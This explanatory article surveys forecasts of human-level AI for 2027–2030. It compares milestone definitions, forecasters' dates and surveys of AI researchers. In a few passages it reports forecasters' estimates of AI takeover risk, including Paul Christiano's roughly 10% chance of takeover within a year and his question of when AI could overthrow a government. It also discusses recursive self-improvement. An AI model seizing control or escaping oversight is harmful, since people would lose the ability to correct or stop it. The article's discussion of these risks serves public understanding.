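# Forecasts of human-level AI between 2027 and 2030, and their use in personal decisions about career and saving

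## What is being predicted when someone says human-level AI will arrive by 2027 or 2030?

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that matches people across most intellectual work, such as writing software, preparing a legal case or running a research project. Many AI company heads, researchers and forecasters now expect it between 2027 and 2030, while large surveys of AI researchers give dates decades later. People in the field call these forecasts timelines. The best timelines give the probability, for each year, that AI will have reached a stated milestone by then. Timelines differ partly because people disagree about how fast the technology will move, but also, to a surprising extent, because they use the same name for different events.

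Human-level AI is usually called AGI, short for artificial general intelligence. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, credits the researcher Ben Goertzel with introducing the term around 2007, as a contrast to "narrow" programs that can only play chess. *AGI*, an overview by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, cites an older definition from 1997, in which Mark Gubrud described machines usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A precise definition has to specify which tasks count and which humans AI is compared with. Todd notes that AI already beats a randomly chosen person at olympiad mathematics, but sensibly argues that the useful comparison is with someone trained for the job, because employers don't hire at random.

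The term "AGI" is vague enough that three industry leaders who disagreed in September 2026 about whether it had arrived could all be right by their own understanding of it. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that "for me personally" it had. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times that such declarations were premature, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026). Legg is a director of that institute, whose launch essay reserves the term for a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain.

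### What AI can already do

GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the operation of a computer, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work through a command line. ARC-AGI-3 places a system in an unfamiliar environment without instructions and leaves it to work out the goal. Astra scored 62.7% on it in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that kept its reasoning between requests, so a technical detail of the set-up can change how capable the model appears. A stronger, unreleased OpenAI model produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematics problem, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and check the proof.

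For software, forecasters rely on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the longest time horizon at 80% success as an hour and a half on April 20, 2026. On May 8, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a time horizon of three hours and six minutes.

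Those hours are an average over very uneven abilities. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the horizon at 50% success about twenty times longer for software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check. The horizon is two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from AI companies' internal work than on METR's own set. Early in 2026, Todd listed things that AI still did worse than almost anyone: managing a job that takes more than a couple of days, dealing with people who are trying to cheat it, and learning from experience over longer than about a week. Some items on a list like that become outdated within months, and the DeepMind Institute's essay concedes that current systems fail at some basic tasks but predicts that the gaps will close soon. Forecasters mostly still have to predict when AI will handle the slow, vague, hard-to-check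 parts of a job as well as it now handles the checkable ones.

### Seven milestones, roughly from the least demanding to the most

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has largely stopped using the term AGI. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) instead defines a series of narrower milestones, including Automated Coder, Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). Shane Legg used the term "minimal AGI" in an interview, which The Decoder summarises in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote its own definition of AGI for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of experts and experienced forecasters. The organisation AI Impacts surveys AI researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace,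 Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact wording.

| Milestone | Work it covers | Standard to reach | Price or sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Software engineering at a leading AI company | The company would rather lose its human engineers than stop using AI for coding | The company's own computers suffice |
| SAR | All AI research and development | The company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI | The company's own computers suffice |
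| Minimal AGI | The cognitive tasks that most people typically perform | An ordinary person | No condition |
| AGI (LEAP) | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | On sale, at no more than five times the human cost |
| TED-AI | Virtually all intellectual tasks | At least as good as top human experts | Need not be on sale |
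| HLMI | Every task | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers |

The order is rough because the definitions differ both in how much work they cover and in how good the AI has to be at it. The AI Futures Project defines an Automated Coder narrowly, as an AI that, if placed in a present-day AI company, could get as much coding done on its own as the company's human coders could without any AI. A SAR must also match the company's top researcher in what the group calls research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. An AI could meet this definition without being useful in a hospital or a law firm.

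One of the main disagreements is over how long the step from SAR to TED-AI would take. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects it to be quick, because a company with a SAR would use it to build better AI. In some of the AI Futures Project's December 2025 simulations, AI went from SAR to superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans at virtually everything intellectual) within months, but in others the acceleration faded and further progress had to wait for more computing power.

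Minimal AGI is the reverse of SAR, because it covers a broad range of tasks but sets a modest standard. Legg's test for it is still demanding, since he would give teams of people months, and full access to every detail of the system, to look for a typical human task that it fails. A model could solve a century-old mathematics problem and still fail this test. Legg expects "full AGI", which includes feats such as producing a new scientific theory or a symphony, three to six years after minimal AGI. Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, seems to mean something closer to full AGI. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, describes Hassabis's "Einstein Test", in which a system is trained only on what physicists knew in 1911 and must arrive at general relativity. The two founders therefore seem to use "AGI" for events that Legg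 expects to be years apart.

TED-AI is measured against more skilled people than LEAP's AGI, but it could easily come first. The AI Futures Project would count a system as TED-AI if it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. The system would still qualify if it stayed in the laboratory or cost ten times as much as the people it could replace, but it would then fail LEAP's definition. The LEAP forecast also depends on opinion, since panellists predict when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists.

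The AI Impacts pair is the most demanding because "every task" includes physical work, so machines must be able to wire a house as well as draft the contract for it. The survey excludes only aspects of work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. The definitions of HLMI and full automation of labour look almost identical, yet the survey produced a date of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour, and Grace and colleagues do not know why. Because a change from "tasks" to "occupations" can accompany a difference of 69 years, any date quoted from this literature needs its definition.

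### In the laboratory, on sale, in the economy

Mowshowitz separates the time until someone develops a capability from the time until it affects the physical world. For most readers, it helps to add a third event between the two, when the capability goes on sale.

The Navier–Stokes proof shows the first gap, because the model that found it was not available to customers. AGI Society rightly points out that abilities spread over several systems do not add up to one system that has them all. Of the seven, only LEAP's AGI has to be a product. SAR, TED-AI and the two AI Impacts milestones could all arrive before any customer has access. Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". For the individual tasks in the same survey, such as folding laundry, "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do the task in under a year if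 it chose to. A task could therefore count as feasible before anyone had started work on such a system.

None of the seven is an economic event, though METR lists two definitions that are, $100 billion in profits and world economic growth of 10% a year. "Transformative AI", a related term, means AI that changes society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Once an AI can do a job, there is a lag before that job, its pay or the wider economy changes. The length of this adoption lag depends on regulation, cost and how quickly firms reorganise. For this reason, METR treats the effect on wages and employment as an open question. Someone choosing a degree or a savings rate cares mainly about the economic event, but most of the well-known dates are forecasts of something else.

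### Most likely year, median, and "by 2030"

Suppose a forecaster gives these probabilities for the arrival of some milestone.

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 25% | 25% |
| 2028 | 15% | 40% |
| 2029 | 10% | 50% |
| 2030 | 8% | 58% |
| Later or never | 42% | |

The most likely single year, or mode, is 2027. The median is the end of 2029, the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. So under this forecast, 2027 is the most likely year, but human-level AI still probably won't arrive in 2027. The forecast has no average date because part of the last 42% is the probability that human-level AI never arrives. The probability of arrival "by 2030" is 50% if the speaker means the start of that year and 58% if the speaker means the end.

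In these forecasts, the single most likely year (the mode) usually comes before the median. The milestone cannot arrive in the past but could arrive many decades from now, and those late possibilities make the median later without changing the mode. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 10% chance of full coding automation by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. His forecast spreads the 40 percentage points before the median over five years and the 40 after it over about 53.

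Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues built the detailed scenario in *AI 2027* (2025) around 2027, though they did not think superhuman AI would probably arrive by then. In a note added in November 2025, they explained that 2027 was their most likely year at publication and that their medians were "somewhat longer". In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI, defined as TED-AI, was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031 (AI Futures Project, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, 2026). The choice of 2027 also partly reflects Kokotajlo's earlier median, which was 2027 when drafting began in January 2024 and moved to 2028 shortly before publication.

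Naming a scenario after its most likely year is defensible, but it was bound to mislead people who read only the title. When the group published later dates in the winter of 2025–26, the Guardian, the Independent and other papers compared the old most likely year with the new model's central estimate, which exaggerated the change. A like-for-like comparison would have shown Kokotajlo's median moving from 2028 to December 2030. It has since moved earlier.

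Some forecasts don't state a probability. Anthropic has predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* complains that the company hasn't made clear how confident it is. The phrase "we expect" suggests a probability above 50%, but the company's statements don't all suggest the same confidence. Nobody can fairly score such a prediction, or use it in a calculation, without first guessing a probability.

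Other forecasts give a number that depends on a condition. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecast that SAR would likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The same post calls for such a slowdown, so the condition may not hold. Someone who gives SAR a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody slows down, and sees a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule that year out, has an overall probability for 2027 of 45% (75% of 60%).

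LEAP's headline date of 2050 is also conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100 and, if that happens, a median year of 2050. If we treat those answers as one person's view, the chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%. The cumulative chance does not reach 50% until about 2057.

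## Who expects human-level AI by 2030, and who does not?

Within about two weeks in November 2026, several well-known forecasters moved their dates for human-level AI earlier, mostly after METR published a study of how quickly Anthropic's research was progressing. Others read the same study and kept later dates.

The table lists forecasts that named people and groups have made public, some of them through news reports. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon'*, reports Demis Hassabis's date, and Digg (2026), in *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*, reports Legg's. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, covers the new date from Sentinel, a small forecasting group. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave his forecast in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sam Altman of OpenAI in a company livestream, and Elon Musk at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The statements by Amodei,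 Altman and Musk predate the METR study and the Navier–Stokes proof, so they may not match what the three think now.

| Forecaster | Date of statement | Milestone | Probability | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | January 2026 | AI smarter than any one person | None given | 2026, or 2027 at the latest |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | SAR; TED-AI | "Likely"; 35–65% (both without a slowdown) | 2027 |
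| Zvi Mowshowitz | November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% | 2027 |
| Shane Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65%, provisionally | Before 2028 |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence | About a third, without a slowdown | Within a year |
| Scott Alexander | 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% | By 2027 |
| Sam Altman | October 2025 | An automated AI researcher | None given (a company goal) | March 2028 |
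| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | 50% | About 2028 |
| Dario Amodei | February 2026 | "A country of geniuses in a data center" | About 50% | Within one to three years |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI, meaning the full range of human cognitive abilities | None given | 2028 or 2029 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | None given | By 2030 |
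| François Chollet | August 2025 | AGI | None given | About 2030 |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | AI better than any human expert, after a runaway speed-up of AI research | 10–20% | Before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation of work | 50% | 2040 |

The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review of the industry, also predicts "AGI 2027". It doesn't define AGI, so people could disagree about whether the prediction came true.

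### Why so many dates moved in November

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. According to a summary of an earlier appearance on the Limitless Podcast, he put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 60%. Earlier in 2026, he would still have said superintelligence was most of a decade away.

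Patel's argument starts with mathematics. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. Patel concedes that AI has done best on well-defined problems with checkable answers, and cites an essay in which the philosopher Toby Ord finds "very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions". But he thinks this weakness matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians mostly want understanding, so a long list of settled conjectures has limited value to them. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model better, which it can test by experiment.

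Patel adds that much progress in AI has come from combining ideas that researchers already had. A 2017 paper introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but many researchers had already worked on attention, its central mechanism. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. A tireless system that has read everything might find many such combinations. This is plausible, though it depends on how easily a company can test them. Software can check a proof quickly, but a training method that works in a small experiment may fail in a full-sized run that takes months.

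Patel also cites the companies' own figures. Anthropic estimated that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used internal coding agents most increased their use from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 a day by the end of August. The OpenAI figure measures how much AI the researchers use, and only indirectly how much more they get done.

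Paul Christiano reached a similar view. He helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, later headed safety at the US government's AI institute, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and put the risk of AI taking over in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano pointed to the METR study and to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month. When he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto a week before the interview, he called an AI takeover within three years a high risk.

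Christiano worries that AI companies are automating their own research, because more and better AI labour speeds up the research, which in turn produces better AI labour. He is unsure about the timing. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him treating it as an open and urgent question whether AI able to overthrow a government is three, six or twelve months away. He gives superintelligence a one-third chance of arriving within the year, which means he thinks it probably will not arrive that soon.

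Mowshowitz thinks the November forecasts moved in the right direction but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028. Part of his reasoning is that a small difference in how fast an exponential process speeds up can greatly change when it reaches a given level. He also asks why anyone needed METR's visit to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their internal pace.

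Sentinel's new date calls for some caution, because its forecasters disagreed widely about the old one. Sentinel had asked them when AI would be much better than the best human at every cognitive task, assuming no slowdown and no catastrophe. Their five medians were 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050, and the group's date of 2031 was the middle answer. If one of the two people who said 2030 had said 2040 instead, the group's date would have been 2038.

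The company leaders argue in less detail. Amodei argues that capabilities have grown steadily as companies added computing power and data, and that AI now helps to write its own successors. He gave about a 90% chance of reaching his milestone within ten years, but he is much less confident about any particular year. Altman's March 2028 date is a target that OpenAI set, and he said when announcing it that the company might miss it.

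### What the models may lack

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has argued for years that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence, however large they become. He thinks an intelligent system needs a model of how the physical world behaves, lasting memory and the ability to plan, and that text alone cannot supply these. In 2023 he often added that errors build up because a language model produces text one word-piece at a time. If each piece has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, an answer of *n* pieces stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *e* at 1% and *n* at 1,000, that is about 0.004%, so by this argument long answers should almost always fail.

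Events in 2026 have made that calculation outdated. It assumes that errors are independent and that a model never recovers from one, but current models check their work and correct mistakes. Otherwise no model could complete three-hour software tasks four times out of five or write a research-length proof. LeCun's point about the physical world has held up better, because most of the impressive results have come from mathematics and software, where a system can practise without acting in the physical world.

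Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, published an essay in 2022 called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Progress since then has contradicted its title. But Marcus also argued that neural networks would need to work together with rule-based software, and AI's most impressive mathematical results do rely on a rule-based proof checker. In December 2024 he made a more testable prediction, betting the policy researcher Miles Brundage that AI would manage fewer than eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing a Pulitzer-standard book, learning almost any new video game within hours, and turning mathematical proofs into a form that software can check. OpenAI's formal Navier–Stokes proof suggests that AI has more or less managed the last of these. Several of the other tasks are matters of taste, so they may be hard to judge.

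François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, rather than how many it has. In 2024 he thought that language models mostly reapplied patterns from their training and had diverted effort from more promising research. That December, an OpenAI model scored 87.5% on his original test in a high-cost set-up. By August 2025 Chollet had cut his estimate for AGI from about ten years to about five, because newer models could adapt to some problems unlike those they had trained on. His date is now close to Patel's, though people still cite him as a sceptic.

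In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepts much of the evidence for rapid progress. He expects models to become superhuman within a few years at engineering work on large clusters of chips, which would make experiments far easier for researchers to run. But he doubts that this will make the models "dramatically different in nature", and suspects that people inside AI companies generalise from the part of their work that AI has improved most.

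In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replies to a reader who uses AI at work every day and saw nothing like the progress Patel had described. Patel concedes that today's models lack basic learning abilities and that GPT-6 cannot automate all white-collar work. Patel and the sceptics therefore largely agree about what current models can do in an office, but they disagree about whether AI researchers, human or artificial, will supply the missing abilities within a few years.

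### Data, computing power and the physical world

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that automated research can get very far ahead of everything else. In a 2025 podcast, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, he and Tamay Besiroglu compared AI with the Industrial Revolution. They argued that the revolution depended on changes in agriculture, transport, law and finance as well as on more horsepower. These changes happened at about the same time, and each made the others more useful. On this view, very clever AI is only one of many changes needed to transform the economy.

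Erdil has since moved his forecasts earlier. In a debate moderated by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gave 2040 as his median for full automation and a 10–20% chance of a "software-only singularity" over the next three years. This is a feedback loop in which a fixed stock of computing power, with little new real-world data, yields something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence so far is too weak to justify a high probability. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance at more than 50%. He expects automated researchers to overcome weaknesses such as models' need for large amounts of data to learn anything, after which the models could pick up other skills quickly from experience.

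The two men's probabilities therefore differ by a factor of about three to five, which neither regards as a huge difference. Both think that even the lower figure calls for serious planning. Although Erdil thinks full automation is fourteen years away, he still predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will beat any game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

Karthik Tadepalli at first endorsed METR's conclusions about Anthropic but then had second thoughts. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that METR's study concerns only the automation of AI research. People who expect human-level AI later mostly doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), because AI may need data from hospitals, courts and factories that programming alone can't produce. METR's findings give them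 little reason to change their minds about that step.

Tadepalli also suspects that AI deserves less of the credit for Anthropic's speed. Researchers who work faster can use more computing power for experiments, so Anthropic probably gave them more. In a model Tadepalli takes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, doubling that computing power relative to its usual trend speeds up progress by a factor of 1.24 with no extra help from AI.

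Researchers may overestimate how much AI speeds up their work. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat, staff reported in October 2026 that AI made their work up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI, which few people there would probably accept. When OpenAI asked its researchers about similar trade-offs, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep frontier AI, which by the same calculation implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

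OpenAI asked its staff to compare frontier AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than with no AI. The 1.3 figure therefore leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 contributed, and Tadepalli expects the true figure to be somewhat higher. The sevenfold and twelvefold figures still look much too high for a researcher's work as a whole.

### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a long lag before AI is widely adopted. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy at a similar pace, and deny that the arrival of AGI would mark a sudden break. They don't directly dispute any date in the table.

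They also claimed that there are relatively few intellectual tasks at which people are so limited that AI could far surpass them. Research mathematics now looks like a clear exception, and parts of computer security and software may be others. The argument about adoption doesn't depend on that claim and would hold even if Legg's minimal AGI arrived next year. It may matter more than anything else in this section to someone worried about their job.

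Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, gives reasons to expect both fast and slow adoption of capable AI in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. Companies were slow to adopt computers partly because they had to hire specialists to install, secure and maintain them, whereas a capable AI could do that work itself and even train the staff. But Alexander thinks regulation is a very strong reason to expect a longer delay, and it accounts for much of the probability he gives to a gap of more than three years. One commenter on the blog, who works close to the public sector, describes an office that blocks the ordinary chatbots and supplies an approved one that cannot act as an agent. Much of the office's work is editing text, which chatbots have done competently since GPT-4. So some offices have not yet adopted the AI of 2023, though a firm with more competitors might move faster.

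### Do company leaders exaggerate?

Readers often discount forecasts from people like Altman and Amodei because predicting that human-level AI will arrive soon helps AI companies raise money and recruit staff. But these leaders also see models that nobody outside their companies can use. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Developments they predicted within six months typically took six to 18 months. Most other groups underestimated progress.

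Todd's result suggests multiplying a leader's waiting time by a number between one and three. Multiplying Hassabis's two to three years this way gives a date between late 2028 and late 2035. The calculation is rough, because Todd tested predictions about the near future, and most of them involved much smaller steps than AGI. Still, it shows that a sensible discount for self-interest moves Hassabis's date by years rather than decades.

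AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks date-specific predictions by Musk, Amodei and Altman as missed. However, it had settled only five forecasts in total, and it selects the most attention-grabbing predictions.

People at leading laboratories who have access to unreleased models also disagree. Erdil works for the same company as Hassabis and Legg, but his median date for full automation is more than a decade after Hassabis's date for AGI. Part of that gap comes from the different definitions. Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they have better security, a position that does not promote OpenAI's business.

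Sceptics also have a personal stake in their views. LeCun left Meta to start a company based on the idea that language models are insufficient, and Chollet co-founded one that pursues a different approach to AI. Marcus has spent much of his public career on the limits of neural networks. These interests don't make them wrong, but a reader who discounts Altman's views for self-interest should apply the same test to theirs.

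### Who chooses to forecast AI

Selection bias is the other standard reason to distrust early dates. People who think human-level AI is close have more reason to study when it will arrive than people who think it is a century away. Those who publish detailed timelines therefore probably expect it earlier than equally well-informed people who never took up the subject.

A fair test would use forecasters chosen for something other than their interest in AI. The superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel qualified through their record on mostly political questions, and their median year for AGI, if it arrives this century, was 2047. That is about two decades later than most forecasts in the table, which looks like a large selection effect. But the panel seems to have answered months before the autumn's results, and its definition of AGI requires a product on sale at a limited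 price. Todd also found that superforecasters had underestimated recent progress more than any other group of forecasters he examined. Choosing people with no special interest in AI removes one bias, but it may also exclude those who follow the subject closely enough to notice when it changes.

The November forecasts are not independent. The AI Futures Project, Patel and Christiano all relied on the same METR study, and Patel and Christiano both drew on the same series of mathematical results. The forecasters also talk to one another. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, helped Patel with his essay, and Patel then interviewed both Christiano and Kokotajlo. If METR overestimated the speed-up at Anthropic, all three forecasts are probably too early, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be.

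## What do surveys of researchers and panels of forecasters say?

Surveys of researchers and forecasters mostly give later dates for human-level AI than the individuals who moved their forecasts in November 2026. The survey dates range from 2030 to 2116, partly because the questions and respondents differ so much. The table shows the year by which each group gives its milestone a 50% chance of being reached. Metaculus, in the last row, is a website where anyone can enter a forecast and change it at any time.

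| Survey | When people answered | Who answered | Milestone | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | June to August 2022 | 738 AI researchers in all | HLMI | 2060 |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | 1,714 AI researchers | HLMI | 2047 |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | 774 AI researchers | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | 59 people | AGI | About 2032 to 2037 for the middle half of them |
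| LEAP | April to May 2026 | Experts | AGI | 2050 if it arrives this century, about 2057 overall |
| LEAP | April to May 2026 | Superforecasters | AGI | 2047 if it arrives this century |
| Metaculus | Second half of 2026 | About 1,900 users | "First general AI system" | November 2030 |

### AI researchers since 2016

AI Impacts ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, in 2023 the group wrote to about 20,000 researchers, everyone it could reach who had published in any of six leading conferences and journals. Of these, 2,778 replied between October 5 and 24. The 2022 survey covered only two of the six venues.

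On average, the 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of being feasible by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date had moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. It then came forward by 13 years in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the four added venues had similar opinions to the rest, so the wider sample doesn't explain the change. For the 32 individual tasks in both surveys, the 50% date came forward by only one year on average. Those dates were nearer and so had less room to move, but the contrast still suggests that researchers are rather unsure of their dates for "every task".

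Each respondent gave three points on a curve, such as a 10% chance within five years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's points and then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement.

When forecasts are averaged, the 50% date can depend on a few people's answers. Suppose that 51 of 100 people are sure HLMI will arrive in 2035 and the other 49 are sure it will arrive in 2100. Their average reaches 50% in 2035. If two of the 51 change their minds, it doesn't reach 50% until 2100. Real answers are spread over more years, but in a divided group a few changes of mind can still move the date a long way. The 10% by 2027 is also an average, so it may come largely from a minority who thought early arrival quite likely.

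The wording of the question shifts the forecast about as much as a year of dramatic progress. AI Impacts gave half of the respondents fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked for the probability of HLMI by each. It gave the other half fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and asked for the years. The two questions are logically equivalent, but respondents given fixed years put the 50% date 34 years away, in about 2057, while those given fixed probabilities put it 17 years away, in about 2040. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers.

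The question's wording had the same effect in 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts used both wordings each time, so a change in wording doesn't explain the move towards earlier dates. The date itself is much less certain, and 2047 is probably better read as 2040 or 2057, depending on the wording.

### Why the 2023 survey gives both 2047 and 2116

The respondents who considered full automation of labour gave it a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every job too. It is therefore hard to see how one person could coherently give 2047 for every task and 2116 for every job. The gap also appeared in the 2016 survey, at 75 years, and in the 2022 survey, at 104 years, so it isn't an accident of one sample.

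Grace and colleagues point to two differences between the questions that might explain the gap. First, AI Impacts told people to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption" only when it asked about HLMI. This could explain some of the gap, but it could explain most of it only if researchers thought it quite likely that some disaster would hold science back for decades.

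The other difference seems a more promising explanation. Before asking about full automation, AI Impacts asked respondents when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. It then asked them to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of such an occupation will probably give a later date than someone who has just read the abstract phrase "every task".

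Picturing hard cases is often a good way to forecast, which favours the later date. But answers to another question in the survey support the earlier one. AI Impacts asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. If each area continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, or about 2042. That is close to the HLMI date of 2047 and more than 70 years before the date for full automation. So 2047 looks like the better summary of how fast researchers thought AI was moving, although the two answers are so far apart that neither is very reliable.

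Grace and colleagues also asked what would happen after HLMI. The median respondent saw about an even chance that the argument for an "intelligence explosion" is broadly correct, meaning that AI would do nearly all research and development and, within five years, technological progress would become more than ten times faster. Yet the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and 60% within 30 years. Respondents seem to have taken the argument seriously without expecting large effects soon after HLMI. Their answers had hardly changed since 2016.

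AI Impacts repeated the survey with more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Todd, the researchers' median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematics problem of Millennium Prize standard was about 2054, and OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof in the same month as the survey results.

LEAP's experts had disagreed widely about the same milestone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2025 a quarter of them gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%. Both surveys asked people with relevant expertise about a fairly well-defined event that turned out to be less than two years away. HLMI is much less clearly defined, so there is little reason to expect their forecasts of when it will arrive to be more reliable.

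### Who takes part

About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 completed the survey. The published figures are averages, so answers from the other 85% could have changed them considerably. If respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and everyone else would have given it 30%, the figure for the whole group would be 33%. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected such a bias, arguing that many researchers aren't very concerned about the risks of AI, so they may not have opened the survey and would have answered it differently.

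AI Impacts has a fairly good reply. Its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end. Respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction or a similar disaster, the same as everyone else. This supports the survey's figure for extinction, but the two groups could still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive.

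The best evidence of bias in the dates comes from where researchers studied, and it suggests that a representative sample would have given a slightly earlier date, not a later one. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI sooner than those who studied in North America, but were only 84% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. AI Impacts still describes the forecasts as rough estimates, and Grace and colleagues point out that the respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

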